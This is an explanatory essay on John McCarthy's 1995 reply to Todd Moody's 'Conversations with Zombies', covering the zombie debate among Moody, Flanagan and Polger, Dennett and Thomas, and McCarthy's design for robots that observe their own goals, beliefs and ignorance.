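# John McCarthy's "Todd Moody's Zombies" and his functionalist view of consciousness

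## What did Todd Moody argue about zombies?

The philosopher Todd Moody imagined a world whose people speak and act much as we do but experience nothing, and he asked whether their behaviour would reveal the difference. He thought it would, but only in what a whole society of such people could come to talk about. In a three-page commentary, *Todd Moody's Zombies*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1995) answered that beings able to behave like humans would need processes with all the observable qualities of human consciousness. He also argued that Moody described zombies inconsistently.

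McCarthy, of Stanford University, was a founder of artificial intelligence. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *John McCarthy* (2024), he believed that brains somehow represent knowledge explicitly and reason about it, and he wanted computers to do the same. Moody had taught philosophy at Saint Joseph's University in Philadelphia since 1983 and had written a book on philosophy and artificial intelligence. His five-page article *Conversations with Zombies* (Moody, 1994) appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

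In December 1995 the journal ran a symposium on Moody's short article under the title "Zombie Earth". The contents list from the publisher, Imprint Academic, shows eleven commentaries. Flanagan and Polger's *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness* came first and Dennett's *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* (1995) second. The other contributors were Güzeldere, Lanier, McCarthy, Bringsjord, Midgley, Elitzur, Chandler, Hodgson and Tart. McCarthy's piece is on pages 345 to 347, and Moody's reply to the commentaries, "Why Zombies Won't Stay Dead", closes the symposium on pages 365 to 372.

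### Zombies and the ideas around them

A zombie, in philosophy, is a being that behaves like a conscious human and has no experience. It is not the shambling corpse of the films. It goes to work, complains about the coffee and says that its knee hurts, but there is nothing it is like to be it. The idea is older than the name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* traces it to G. F. Stout, who in 1931 described a world where human bodies build bridges, speak in Parliament and argue about materialism without any experience ever occurring. Stout found this incredible. Robert Kirk put zombies to work in 1974 as a counterexample to materialism, the view that everything real, minds included, is physical. (Philosophers now more often call the view physicalism.)

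Zombies lack what philosophers call qualia, the felt qualities of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* gives as examples the feel of sandpaper under the fingers, the smell of a skunk, and the difference between looking at a bright turquoise patch in a paint store and looking at a dull brown one.

Stout argued against the view that consciousness is an epiphenomenon, something that a process causes but that has no effect on the process. T. H. Huxley, who held this view, compared mental events to a locomotive's steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the work of the engine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) gives the example of a person who touches a hot stove and pulls the hand away before feeling the pain, so the pain cannot have caused the movement. An epiphenomenalist holds that pain doesn't cause the movement in milder cases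 either, and that some event in the brain causes both.

Functionalism is the view that what a mental state does makes it the kind of state it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the usual example, pain. Bodily injury tends to cause pain, which tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, unless a stronger desire prevents it, wincing or moaning. On this view, whatever plays this role in a creature is pain in that creature. It may be a kind of neural activity in humans, and it could be something in silicon in an android.

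A philosopher who applies functionalism to experience as well as thought must deny that a zombie could share our whole functional organisation, because any being in a state that plays the role of pain is in pain. But a philosopher can also give a functional account of thinking, recognising and speaking that leaves out experience. Owen Flanagan read the computational functionalism of his day in this second way, and Moody starts from a thesis that Flanagan named in 1991.

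Conscious inessentialism is the thesis that any mental activity we perform consciously could in principle go on without consciousness. For example, when you recognise a friend across the street, you have a particular feeling of familiarity. If the thesis is true, a system could pick out the same face, connect it with the same name and history, and wave, without feeling anything. The thesis does not imply that any such system exists or that we lack consciousness.

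A zombie that matches us only in behaviour says and does what a person would, but it might have circuits instead of neurons. A stricter kind of zombie is also a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human. Many materialists accept that the behavioural kind is possible, since a difference in internal structure could explain why it lacks experience. They cannot accept that the physical duplicate is possible, because on their view the physical facts determine all the mental ones.

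Moody does not fix on the stricter kind. He introduces the zombie as a "behaviourally indiscernible but insentient simulacrum" of a human thinker, and he remarks that the same puzzle comes back for any physical description one might give. When he turns to his imaginary world, he stipulates only that its people behave in ways "very similar to ours". His argument runs on behaviour throughout, above all on speech. (Güzeldere's *Varieties of Zombiehood* (1995) sorts zombies into three kinds and bases its objection to Moody on the sorting.)

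### From one unconscious act to a world of zombies

Moody begins with what a scientific description of the mind can establish. A functional description connects inputs to behaviour through computations. He says it is a contingent fact that some of these computations come with consciousness, meaning it could have been otherwise. A physical description replaces the computations with causes, and the link to consciousness is just as contingent. Observation can establish that certain observable states regularly occur with experience, but not that they must.

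Moody finds further support for conscious inessentialism in cognitive psychology, where research increasingly suggests that the main processing behind recognising one another, solving problems and using language happens outside consciousness. He sees this as a drift "towards a kind of epiphenomenalism", and counts artificial intelligence as part of it. He also cites John Searle, a critic of functionalism, who held that two systems could behave identically even if only one was conscious.

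Moody says that people think a piece of behaviour requires consciousness only because it seems to require mental activity. If no mental activity requires consciousness, then no behaviour does either, and so a zombie is possible. If one zombie is possible, so is a planet of them. Natural selection acts on what organisms do. If organisms could do everything they do without consciousness, then consciousness makes no difference to natural selection, and a whole population with our sort of intelligence could have evolved without it.

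Conscious inessentialism seems to imply that if visitors from that planet came here, we could never identify them as zombies, because their behaviour need not differ from ours. Moody accepts that we would not find a distinguishing clue, which he calls a "mark of zombiehood", in any one individual, but he proposes to look for it in speech communities.

### Zombie-English

The visitors speak a language that looks like English, but some of its words must differ in meaning from ours. Moody starts with "understand" because of Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese produces passable Chinese answers by following rules. Moody says that understanding Chinese is more than being able to produce the answers, since there is also something it is like to understand. There is nothing it is like for a zombie to do anything, so when a zombie says "understand", the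 word can refer only to the outward performance. Moody marks such words with a superscript z. Zombies understandᶻ many of the things we understand, have beliefsᶻ and memoriesᶻ, and can be puzzledᶻ.

The superscript makes little difference in most subjects. Zombie mathematics and natural science would probably be very like ours. The differences appear in philosophy, and Moody develops the example of dreaming furthest.

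Moody argued that zombies could not understand our explanation of dreams as things we experience while asleep. Their word "experience" has at most a behavioural meaning, and their word "conscious" can only mean responsive to the environment. A sleeping zombie has presumably largely stopped responding, so zombies would take our explanation as the odd claim that unresponsive people are responding.

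Still, the zombies could have something like dreams. On wakingᶻ, a zombie might find that it has acquired apparent memoriesᶻ that clash with everything else it believesᶻ. For example, it might seemᶻ to rememberᶻ flying over the harbour during the night, but also rememberᶻ going to bed at eleven and knowᶻ that nobody can fly. If this happened to zombies often enough, they might call it dreamingᶻ. The word would refer to the arrival of the odd memoryᶻ, not to anything the sleeper had lived through.

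Moody then imagines zombie philosophers reading human philosophers, who disagree about whether dreams are experiences at all. In the 1970s, Daniel Dennett suggested that they may not be. Perhaps we wake with ready-made memories, like cassettes slotted into a player, and only seem to remember having dreamed. Blackmore (2004), in *A retroselection theory of dreams*, quotes Dennett's line that "it is not like anything to dream". On Dennett's view, the feel comes only afterwards, with the memory. Zombie philosophers would understand this position, since it comes close to describing dreamingᶻ, though they would lack even the feel that Dennett allows to the memory. The opposing view, which most of us consider common sense, would mystify them. So zombies could dreamᶻ and talk about it, but dreamingᶻ would not be a philosophical problem for them in the way that dreaming is for us.

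Moody thinks zombies would also fail to understand other topics, such as the problem of how I can know that anyone besides me has experiences. They could perhaps ponderᶻ an "other zombies" problem, about whether some beings have experienceᶻ accompanied by a quality that zombies cannot fathomᶻ, but the question would be unlikely to occur to them before they met us. Our talk of consciousness as something more than being the subjectᶻ of experiencesᶻ would always baffle them.

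Moody also finds it hard to see how zombies could understand the inverted spectrum, the old puzzle about whether two people who both call tomatoes red and grass green might have their colour experiences swapped, so that tomatoes look to one of them as grass looks to the other. In his view, the puzzle depends on an idea of "internal seeing" for which zombies have no use. Human philosophers understand the puzzle, even those who dismiss it as a pseudo-problem.

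Moody illustrates internal seeing with an example from the *Terminator* films, which he credits to Jonathan Shear. The films sometimes show the world through the robot's eyes, with readouts of distance and velocity across the bottom of the picture. We understand this immediately because we can conceive of looking at the readouts while also looking at the world. The device would mean nothing to a zombie audience. Shear added that it also makes no sense within the film if the Terminator is supposed to be a zombie-like automaton.

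### What Moody concluded

Moody says that zombies could talk about consciousness. Zombies who grew up among us could learn to speak as fluently as we do, even when the conversation turned to the philosophy of dreams or of consciousness. In his view, such talk does not require consciousness, but the concepts could not emerge without it in a community that did not already have them. A world of zombies therefore "could not originate these exact concepts". Left to themselves, zombies would have what we would see as gaps in their vocabulary, and some of our concepts would be permanently untranslatable into their language.

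Moody argues that the two kinds of society would necessarily behave differently because they would have different concepts. He concludes that "at the level of culture, conscious inessentialism is false." He calls this a qualification of the thesis, which he thinks still holds for any activity of any single speaker. Flanagan and Polger summarize his reasoning in two premises. The first is that if conscious inessentialism were true, we could not distinguish zombies from conscious creatures. The second is that we could tell that the people of Zombie Earth are zombies. The conclusion is that the thesis is false, or at least needs qualifying.

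Moody grants that a people might fail to philosophise about internal seeing without being zombies, so the absence of debate would not be enough to identify zombies. We would start to suspect that they were zombies if we tried to explain the problem to them and could not, and further study of their concepts would then reveal the gaps. He describes this as a kind of hermeneutic analysis, an interpretation of what people say and what they can be brought to see, and argues that natural science would not find the difference.

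Zombie science would have the same methods as ours, and zombie scientists would have to put consciousness beyond its scope. Moody imagines our scientists giving the zombies what they believe is a complete explanation of human consciousness. However complete it was, the zombies would still have no inklingᶻ of what it was supposed to explain.

Moody compares the zombies' position to that of most people faced with mystics' reports. We can repeat what mystics say about a higher consciousness without really knowing what we are talking about, while the mystics seem to understand one another. He also imagines a few zombies who discover a discipline that, after long practice, makes them conscious. The other zombies could easily dismiss the result as marginal or pathological. Moody infers that most people's unfamiliarity with mystical experience is no reason to dismiss it, though he does not claim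 that this proves the experience valid.

### What follows about materialism

Kirk had found it hard to see how any intelligible materialism could be true if zombies are logically possible and we are sentient. Moody also presents Thomas Nagel's more cautious position. Nagel argued that no physical description can capture some facts about conscious beings, because those facts are subjective, but he denied that this requires a nonphysical substance. His argument led him to a dual aspect theory, in which natural science can describe one aspect of reality but not the other. He admitted that the theory was largely hand waving.

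Moody agrees that the zombie story counts against materialism. He says the difference between the zombies and us is real but has no place in the natural order as materialists conceive it, and shows up there only because we can talk about it. Still, he is agnostic about what minds and persons ultimately are. He adopts neither dualism, the view that mind and matter are separate kinds of thing, nor Nagel's theory. In his opinion, Nagel's theory stays materialist about substances, moves the difficulty to their properties, and never explains why the stuff of the world should have two irreducibly distinct sorts of property. Because he thinks natural science is radically incomplete about consciousness, he concludes that nobody is entitled to insist that materialism is true or to reject nonmaterialist hypotheses and research programmes in advance.

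## Why did McCarthy say that Moody's zombies are inconsistent?

McCarthy made two separate points against Moody: a general claim about what a zombie would need inside it to behave like a human, and the charge that Moody's zombies are inconsistent. The charge takes up only the last four sentences of his commentary. It is fair, given how Moody describes his zombies, but Moody has a better answer to it than McCarthy allowed for.

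### What a zombie would need

McCarthy wrote that zombies would need "what Moody might call pseudo-consciousness" to behave like humans. The word doesn't appear in Moody's article, but McCarthy expected Moody to want a term for the processes that perform the functions of consciousness in a being without experience. He claimed that any useful pseudo-consciousness would "share all the observable qualities of human consciousness", including whatever the zombie could report.

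Suppose a friend asks a zombie why it turned back on the way to the station. A human might answer that she had meant to post a letter and realised at the corner that she had left it on the kitchen table. To give the same answer based on what actually happened, the zombie must have kept some record of what it intended and of noticing its mistake. If the friend keeps asking questions, the zombie will need more records like these to answer as a person would.

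Moody could accept nearly all of this. When he writes that a zombie remembersᶻ something, he means much the same as McCarthy means by pseudo-consciousness. But Moody thought that a society with these processes and no experience would have gaps in what it could talk about, while McCarthy thought that nothing observable would be missing.

McCarthy called his view "an AI doctrine" and gave little argument for it. He admitted his remarks were somewhat speculative, since hardly any AI system built by then had anything like a human level of consciousness. His claim is substantive because he also held that human consciousness is useful, and so is not an epiphenomenon. If observing their own intentions and beliefs helps people get things done, then anyone who builds a machine to do the same things will have to build in something that does the observing. Without this further view, the claim can look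 empty, because if an observable quality is simply one that shows in behaviour, a being with all our behaviour has all of those qualities by definition.

### The contradiction

McCarthy pointed out that the zombies behave like humans on the first page of Moody's article, and that on the third page they express puzzlement about human consciousness. (The puzzled ones are the zombie philosophers who read our literature on dreams.) He ended by asking whether a real Moody zombie wouldn't behave as though it "understood as much about consciousness as Moody does". He left the reasoning to the reader, but it seems to go like this:

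1. Moody's zombies behave like humans.
2. Human behaviour includes what people say about consciousness, and how they respond when someone explains a puzzle about it.
3. Some humans, Moody among them, talk about consciousness with understanding, and others can learn to.
4. So zombies who behave like humans would talk as though they understood it, or could learn to.
5. Moody's zombies stay baffled when we explain it to them.
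6. So Moody has described zombies who both do and don't behave like humans.

Moody can hardly object to counting talk as behaviour, because he lists speech among the things his zombies do. He could point out that plenty of humans are puzzled by talk of consciousness too. In *You Can't Argue with a Zombie*, from the same symposium, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier joked that a zombie differs from a person only in its philosophy, so we can detect zombies only if they happen to be philosophers, and that "Dennett is obviously a zombie". But on Moody's planet every philosopher is baffled, and explanation doesn't help. No human population is known to behave like that, so Moody's account of the zombies is still inconsistent.

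The weak point in McCarthy's charge of inconsistency is the premise that the zombies behave like humans. Moody starts with a zombie we couldn't tell apart from a person, but when he describes his planet he requires only behaviour "very similar to ours". A people could be very similar to us and have no philosophy of mind, so on this reading Moody doesn't contradict himself.

This reading weakens Moody's argument, though. If the people of his planet could differ from us from the start, then their bafflement is just another detail he stipulated, and it can't count against the view that behaviour exactly like ours could occur without experience. Moody would have to show that the lack of experience must cause this difference.

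### Moody's best defence

Moody can answer that he set out to show this contradiction. To prove that there is no largest whole number, a mathematician supposes that there is one and then adds 1 to it, and nobody accuses the mathematician of being inconsistent. Similarly, Moody supposes that conscious inessentialism is true in order to argue against it, and he announces this plan before he describes any puzzled zombies. He also had a reason to want a behavioural mark of zombiehood, because it would answer some philosophers who had argued that the notion of a zombie has no real content since no behaviour could ever distinguish a zombie from a conscious person.

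Moody can also answer McCarthy's closing question. A zombie brought up in Philadelphia would pick up our way of talking, and nothing Moody says rules out its writing *Conversations with Zombies*. The baffled zombies come from a planet where nobody ever had an experience that could start such talk. McCarthy doesn't mention this distinction between individuals and societies, although Moody's whole conclusion depends on it.

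Both answers assume that talk of consciousness could originate only among conscious beings. Moody offers little argument for this assumption beyond his examples of the inverted spectrum and internal seeing. He cites the psychologist Julian Jaynes for his method. Jaynes took the language of the *Iliad* as a sign that its people had a "pre-conscious" kind of mind.

The premise has some appeal. People presumably talk about how pain feels because it feels like something, so one would expect the talk to disappear along with the feeling. The philosopher John Perry seems to have thought similarly. According to David Chalmers's annotated list *zombies on the web*, Perry argued that arguments for zombies assume epiphenomenalism, and that any reasonable zombie would behave differently from us. But Moody can't take Perry's position, because he grants that any single speaker could say all the same things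 without experience.

This makes it hard for Moody to treat individuals and societies differently. A new word has to be coined by one person or a few people, and the thesis that Moody accepts for individuals covers any mental activity, including coining words. So a zombie could do whatever our first speakers did when they coined "dream", and its neighbours could pick up the word, as zombies living among us would. It isn't clear what a society of zombies would then fail to do.

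Moody's account of learning raises a similar difficulty. He allows that zombies who grow up among us could learn to talk glibly about consciousness, yet he says that visiting zombie philosophers would be persistently baffled by such talk. A human visitor whose own people never talked about consciousness could presumably learn to do so. If zombies can learn as well as we can, they should eventually stop seeming baffled too. Moody might say that they would only be repeating phrases, but if they used the phrases correctly, we would have no way to tell that they were zombies.

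McCarthy never connects his claim about pseudo-consciousness with his charge of inconsistency, but the claim helps to answer Moody's defence. Beings that keep track of their own beliefs and intentions, and can report them, would find words for those states useful even if they had no experience.

### How zombies might come to speak of seeing and dreaming

Flanagan and Polger developed this idea in far more detail than McCarthy did. They read Moody's argument as a modus tollens, an inference of the form "if A then B; not B; so not A". They accept that this form is valid but reject both premises. The first premise is that conscious inessentialism would make zombies undetectable, and the second is that we could detect the people of Zombie Earth.

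They reject the conditional premise because conscious inessentialism implies nothing about whether anyone could tell zombies from conscious beings. The thesis could be true even if some zombies were detectable.

Flanagan and Polger's objection to the other premise depends on what Moody means when he says that zombies "could not" originate our concepts. He might mean that it is logically impossible, that it would break the laws of nature, or only that it is very unlikely. To show that something can be very unlikely without being impossible, they imagine the Pope and Mother Teresa having a picnic on the moon within the next month. It won't happen, but it would not break any law of logic or nature. Moody's argument requires an impossibility, so to refute him they only have to describe one way in which the words could arise.

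For "seeing", they imagine zombies who detect trees without experiencing them and notice that other zombies sometimes walk into trees. The zombies invent a warning, "Watch out!", which gets a fellow zombie to turn until its light receptors pick up the tree. In time they start to use "seeing" to mean having one's receptors pointed the right way.

To explain dreams, they suppose that zombies recharge at night and that their speech centres sometimes stay active during recharging. In the morning a zombie reports the resulting sequence, for example, that it saw a tree and Jane was in it. The other zombies call such reports "dreams" and find them useful because they may show what the zombie will do next or how well it recharged. These zombies would not be puzzled by our literature on dreaming, because they would think we were discussing the same thing. Like us, they would ask whether dreams happen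 during sleep or only on waking. They would be wrong about what we meant, but neither side could find that out from the other's behaviour.

Flanagan and Polger also give the zombies an inverted spectrum. A zombie might have two crossed connections. When it looks at grass, it goes into the internal state that makes other zombies say "red", but the second crossing makes it say "green", so it seems normal from outside. Zombies wouldn't need a notion of internal seeing to wonder whether any of their neighbours were wired like this. They could even ask whether some of their neighbours were "zombies", meaning beings who behave correctly but never go into anything like the usual inner states.

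The stories about seeing and dreaming are convincing, and they are enough to refute the claim that zombies could never originate such words. The colour story is less convincing, because a zombie could settle its question by opening up a neighbour and tracing the connections, whereas people who raise the human version of the puzzle usually say it would remain after we had traced every nerve. Even so, the zombies would have a debate that sounded very like ours, which Moody had said they could not have.

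Flanagan and Polger conclude that conscious inessentialism survives and that "Zombies reign". In their view, the remaining question is why evolution produced conscious creatures at all, and they find no good theory. One proposal is that consciousness gives a control centre in the brain only the information it needs. They reply that this doesn't explain why the information has to be conscious. The same reply applies to McCarthy, who gives reasons why a creature would benefit from access to its own states. Flanagan and Polger would grant all these reasons and still ask why the access comes with experience.

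### Dennett's complaint against both sides

Dennett thought that Flanagan and Polger had found Moody's mistake and then repeated it. They had said that words for mental states were "highly unlikely", though not impossible, to evolve among Moody's zombies. Dennett objected that if zombies are behavioural twins of conscious beings, such words must be exactly as likely to appear among them as among us. He is right if the twins are supposed to match us throughout their history. But behaviour on Moody's planet is only very similar to ours, so the likelihood there could be different.

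Dennett introduces the zimbo, a zombie that has beliefsᶻ about its own beliefsᶻ and other inner states. He argues that any zombie able to pass for human must be one. In a demanding Turing test, a judge trying to tell an unseen machine from a person can ask it what it was like to answer the last question. Only a system that can reflect on its own states could answer such questions convincingly. A zimbo would thinkᶻ that it was conscious and suffered pain, and would wonderᶻ why pain had to hurt.

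So far this is McCarthy's pseudo-consciousness under another name. But Dennett argues that nothing is missing from a zimbo, and he supports this by comparing consciousness to health. Someone might propose "health inessentialism", the thesis that something that wasn't healthy at all could in principle do anything a healthy body does, such as pole vaulting or swimming the English Channel. It would then seem a mystery what health is for, but only if we think of health as an extra ingredient added to a body whose parts all work properly. Dennett says that people make this mistake about consciousness when they imagine removing it and leaving every mental capacity in place.

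The comparison explains his view well, but it won't persuade anyone who doesn't already share it. Many people think that experience, unlike health, could be missing from a system in which everything works, and whether they are right is the question at issue. Dennett admits that he can't prove his case in advance. He thinks that belief in zombies would die out if philosophers stopped imagining them wrongly, and he challenges them to defend the idea without making that mistake.

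Some experimental evidence supports the suspicion about imagination. Fischer and Sytsma (2021), in *Zombie Intuitions*, found that people's intuitions changed depending on whether the imagined being was called a "zombie" or a "duplicate". They explain this by saying that the ordinary associations of "zombie" still influence people even when the description rules them out. This is a reason to trust such intuitions less, but it doesn't show that the being described is impossible.

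Moody replied to his commentators in the same issue. He conceded that philosophers' interest in zombies may embarrass the profession, as Dennett complained, but he didn't expect it to end soon. He also seems to have remained unpersuaded that a more complex mechanism would explain consciousness. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, summarises his 2003 essay *Consciousness and Complexity* as arguing that the complexity of the physical system behind a mind brings us no closer to understanding consciousness.

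### How much McCarthy's objection proves

McCarthy's charge of inconsistency does not settle whether zombies are possible. Flanagan and Polger could accept every step of it and still believe that they are. Removing the zombies' bafflement is enough to repair Moody's description. The result is a zombie that follows every debate about dreams, says that it has a rich inner life and writes articles about the problem of consciousness. McCarthy's closing question is no objection to this zombie, since it already behaves as he says a real one would.

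McCarthy's general view leans towards Dennett's. Someone who regards consciousness as a collection of interacting processes will be inclined to say that a zombie with all the processes is conscious. But McCarthy's claim about pseudo-consciousness covers only observable qualities, and he doesn't argue in the commentary that these are the only ones. He shows that Moody's description of zombies is faulty, but he would need another argument to show that no description could work.

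Nigel Thomas (1996), in *Zombie Killer*, gave a one-page argument that applies to the repaired zombie. He considers a zombie with the same cognitive make-up and life history as some human. Like the human, it says that it is conscious. This claim must be true, false or neither, and Thomas argues that each option creates problems.

If the zombie's claim to be conscious is false, the zombie is either lying or mistaken. Systematic lying would take different mental machinery from ours, which the description of zombies rules out. The zombie also wouldn't know when to lie, because philosophers can ask about the inverted spectrum using only words like "see" and "red", which the zombie has to use truthfully the rest of the time. Thomas asks how the zombie could be honestly mistaken when its human twin, who thinks in exactly the same way, is not. And if a zombie can be mistaken about being conscious,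 we can't rule out that we are mistaken too.

The claim might be true if the zombie's words had slightly different meanings, as Moody's superscript suggests. Thomas thinks this doesn't work for the word "qualia". Qualia are supposed to be exactly what has no zombie counterpart, so there is nothing for "qualiaᶻ" to refer to.

The last possibility is that the zombie's claim is meaningless. Thomas replies that a word without a referent doesn't usually make a sentence meaningless. For example, "I have a jabberwock in my pocket" is false. He thinks the only consistent alternative is to hold that everything a zombie says is meaningless, and that Searle could take this position. Searle held that our thoughts are about things without anyone having to interpret them, and he tied this closely to consciousness. But Thomas finds it very hard to believe that speech as apt as a human's could be entirely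 meaningless. In a later version of the paper, Thomas (1998) concluded that zombies "are not conceptually possible".

This goes well beyond McCarthy, but it isn't conclusive. The argument about honest mistakes is the easiest to resist. Someone who carefully reads a stopped clock gets the time wrong but reasons as well as someone who reads a working one. A defender of zombies can say that the human and the zombie also reason alike, but only the human has an experience to reason from. The defender must then accept that the experience makes no difference to anything the human says about it.

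## Which parts of consciousness did McCarthy think a robot needs?

Most of McCarthy's commentary sketches a design for a robot. He asked what a robot would need to hold in mind, and what it would need to be able to find out about itself, to pursue goals as successfully as people do. He covered some items in a single sentence, and much of his reasoning is in his other papers.

### Consciousness as a part of memory

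McCarthy treated consciousness as a subset of an animal's or machine's memory. Many mental processes work only on what is in this subset. For example, you may have known for years that your neighbour is allergic to nuts, but that fact can't affect the dinner you plan for them unless it comes to mind while you are planning.

He had described how a program could work like this in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), a review of Roger Penrose's book *Shadows of the Mind*. Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argued that nobody could build a mind without new physics, and that AI researchers had no idea how to make a program aware of anything. McCarthy answered with an outline of a robot whose knowledge consists entirely of sentences in a logical language. (He admitted that so pure a design would be inefficient. It had the advantage of being quick to describe.)

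This robot can reason only with sentences that are in its consciousness. Its conclusions also enter consciousness, pushing some older sentences out into main memory. If the fact about the nuts is in main memory while the robot plans dinner, it will choose a bad menu even though its reasoning is correct. The robot does whatever it infers it should do. This may be a physical action or a mental one, such as fetching a sentence from main memory. The robot is also designed so that certain facts about its surroundings, such as who has just come into the room, enter consciousness automatically.

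In the commentary, McCarthy divides the contents of consciousness into basic consciousness and consciousness of self. Basic consciousness contains propositions about the world and images of scenes and objects. These images may be remembered or current, and they aren't limited to flat pictures. A hearer's image of speech depends on how well the hearer knows the language, and an image of a solid object draws on touch and on past experience with that kind of object. Consciousness of self contains propositions about the system's own thinking. McCarthy notes that the border between the two is blurred, since "I am hungry" could belong to either.

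McCarthy discussed the second part at greater length in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), where he said that a program is conscious of itself if it has certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes and state of mind. He kept revising the paper until July 2002, and the later abstract distinguishes conscious information differently, as information that the system can observe and that produces further conscious knowledge when observed. This fits the commentary's list of abilities well, because almost every item is something a robot should be able to observe.

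### What a robot should observe about itself

McCarthy lists seven abilities but gives hardly any examples. As an illustration, suppose a household robot has to phone Mike to tell him that dinner has moved to eight o'clock.

McCarthy thought a robot should keep a journal of physical and intellectual events. An ordinary log would record that the robot rang Mike's sister at noon, but this journal would also record what the robot believed then. If she turned up an hour early, the robot could work out that it had told her seven because it still thought dinner was at seven.

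The robot should also observe its goals and form sentences about them. McCarthy warns that a program can follow its goals without being able to observe them, and this warning applies to most of the list. Many programs keep a stack of subgoals, which is a list with the newest item on top. The program works on the top item, removes it when it is done, and moves on to the one underneath. To phone Mike, the robot needs his number, and to get the number it needs the address book, so it puts "find the address book" on top and starts searching the drawers. If it only follows its stack, it can't explain why it is searching, even though the reason is the next item down. It also can't notice that the search has become pointless if Mike walks through the door.

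McCarthy requires the stack to be "observable and not merely obeyable". The robot must be able to turn the contents into a sentence such as "I want the address book because I want to phone Mike", and then reason with that sentence as it would with any other. The simpler robot also contains this information, which guides its behaviour, but it has no way to use it for anything else.

Observing its own intentions saves the robot work. If it intends to stay in the kitchen until eight, it can infer that the bus timetable doesn't matter. An intention can also make something relevant. In *Notes on Self-Awareness* (2004), McCarthy writes that if he intends to drive through Pensacola, he will think about visiting Pat Hayes, his co-author on an early paper. He wanted to keep intentions separate from goals, at least at first. Someone can intend to walk home and still accept a lift. A designer could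 drop the distinction later if it turned out to be useless.

McCarthy thought that a robot also needs to know where its beliefs came from. He expected it to reach most of its important beliefs by nonmonotonic reasoning, whose conclusions may have to be withdrawn when new information arrives. For example, the robot believes that Mike is at the office because it is Tuesday and it has heard nothing to the contrary. Then it hears that he has flu. If it has kept what McCarthy calls a pedigree for each belief, it can also find and revise what it inferred from the old belief, such as that Mike will answer the office phone. Programs known as reason maintenance systems already kept pedigrees in 1995. McCarthy objected, as he had with the stack, that they didn't keep them as sentences the program could reason with and had no routines for producing such sentences from them.

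A robot that keeps pedigrees of its beliefs can answer "Why do I believe p?". McCarthy also wanted it to answer "Why don't I believe p?", and he mentions only this second question in the Penrose review. The second question seems harder, because a belief the robot never formed has no pedigree to consult, so the robot has to work out what is missing.

The sixth ability a robot needs is to treat its entire mental state up to the present as an object, which McCarthy called a context. People can talk for hours on unstated assumptions, such as, in an example from his 2004 notes, that George W. Bush is permanently President of the United States. Everyone can set that assumption aside when they need to, and a robot should be able to do the same with everything it currently believes.

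McCarthy thought this form of introspection especially important for answering Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system of arithmetic has a sentence it cannot prove, and Penrose held that a human can see from outside the system that the sentence is true. McCarthy replied that Penrose reasons about theories in general but never allows a program to do so. McCarthy saw no difference in principle between reasoning about a theory and reasoning about anything else.

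### Choices and free will

Finally, McCarthy thought a robot needs to know which goals it can currently achieve and what its choices are. He claimed in one line of the commentary that understanding one's own choices "constitutes free will", and he later wrote two papers on the idea.

In a paper on free will for robots, McCarthy (2000) separated having choices from being conscious of them. A typical chess program scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score. He credited it with a little free will, and a car with none, because the program considers alternatives. But the program never considers its moves as a set. A human player notices that a position is cramped, meaning that few of the available moves avoid disaster, and may choose a move just because it cramps the opponent. A robot that could think about its options this way might conclude that it had too few and arrange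 to have more next time.

None of this requires the robot to be unpredictable. McCarthy was a compatibilist, meaning he thought free will can exist even if everything that happens is determined. While a robot is still reasoning about what to do, it hasn't computed what it will choose, so it is right to treat an outcome as possible if some sequence of its actions would bring it about. He summed this up as "I can, but I won't", a motto he credited to four-year-old Sarah McCarthy. Many philosophers will feel that he has changed the subject, and he did set aside questions of credit and blame in that paper.

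A remark in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002) is harder to reconcile with what McCarthy wrote about zombies. Noughts and crosses has so few positions that a programmer could store the right move for each one in a table. The resulting program would behave exactly like one that compares moves, but McCarthy says it would have no free will, since free will depends on a system's structure "and not just on its behavior". He therefore accepts that two systems can behave alike while only one has the mental process in question. But in the commentary he argues that anything behaving like a human must contain the processes of pseudo-consciousness. The two positions are compatible if human behaviour is too varied for any table, which seems very likely, but then his claim about zombies is about what could be built in practice.

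### How a robot finds out that it doesn't know

Suppose Mike's number isn't in the address book either. The sensible thing is to ask someone, but first the robot has to conclude that it doesn't know the number and can't work it out. McCarthy expected robots to need this kind of conclusion often. In the slides for *What Will Self-Aware Computer Systems Be?* (2004), he writes it as

¬Knows(I, TTelephone(MMike))

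where ¬ means "not". The doubled letters are deliberate. If the robot wrote Telephone(Mike), ordinary logic would let it replace that expression with the number itself, because the two are the same thing. The formula would then say that the robot doesn't know a certain string of digits, which makes no sense. TTelephone(MMike) stands for the concept of Mike's telephone number, and a robot can have the concept without having the digits.

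It isn't enough for the robot to search its memory and find no entry for Mike. The number might follow from other things it believes, for instance that Mike took over his mother's old number, which the robot does have. It needs to establish that no chain of reasoning from its beliefs ends in Mike's number, and this is where McCarthy saw a logical obstacle:

1. In standard logic, every sentence follows from contradictory beliefs.
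2. So if even one sentence fails to follow from the robot's beliefs, those beliefs are consistent.
3. A robot that proved that it couldn't deduce Mike's number would therefore have proved that its own beliefs were consistent.
4. Gödel showed that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

McCarthy's solution was to have the robot prove something weaker. In 1940 Gödel showed that if the basic axioms of set theory are consistent, they stay consistent when one adds the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. This is called a proof of relative consistency. Likewise, the robot can prove that if its beliefs are consistent, Mike's number doesn't follow from them. It might do so by checking that the number could end in either 4 or 5 without contradicting anything else it believes. McCarthy thought the cases of most interest to AI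 wouldn't need the complications of Gödel's proof.

The drawback is small, because if the robot's beliefs do contradict one another, everything else it has deduced is unreliable too, not just its conclusion about Mike's number.

Sometimes a robot can learn a fact from its own lack of awareness. McCarthy gives this formula in the 2004 notes:

Knows(Machine, (∀s′)(LowBattery(s′) → Aware(LowBattery(s′))), s)

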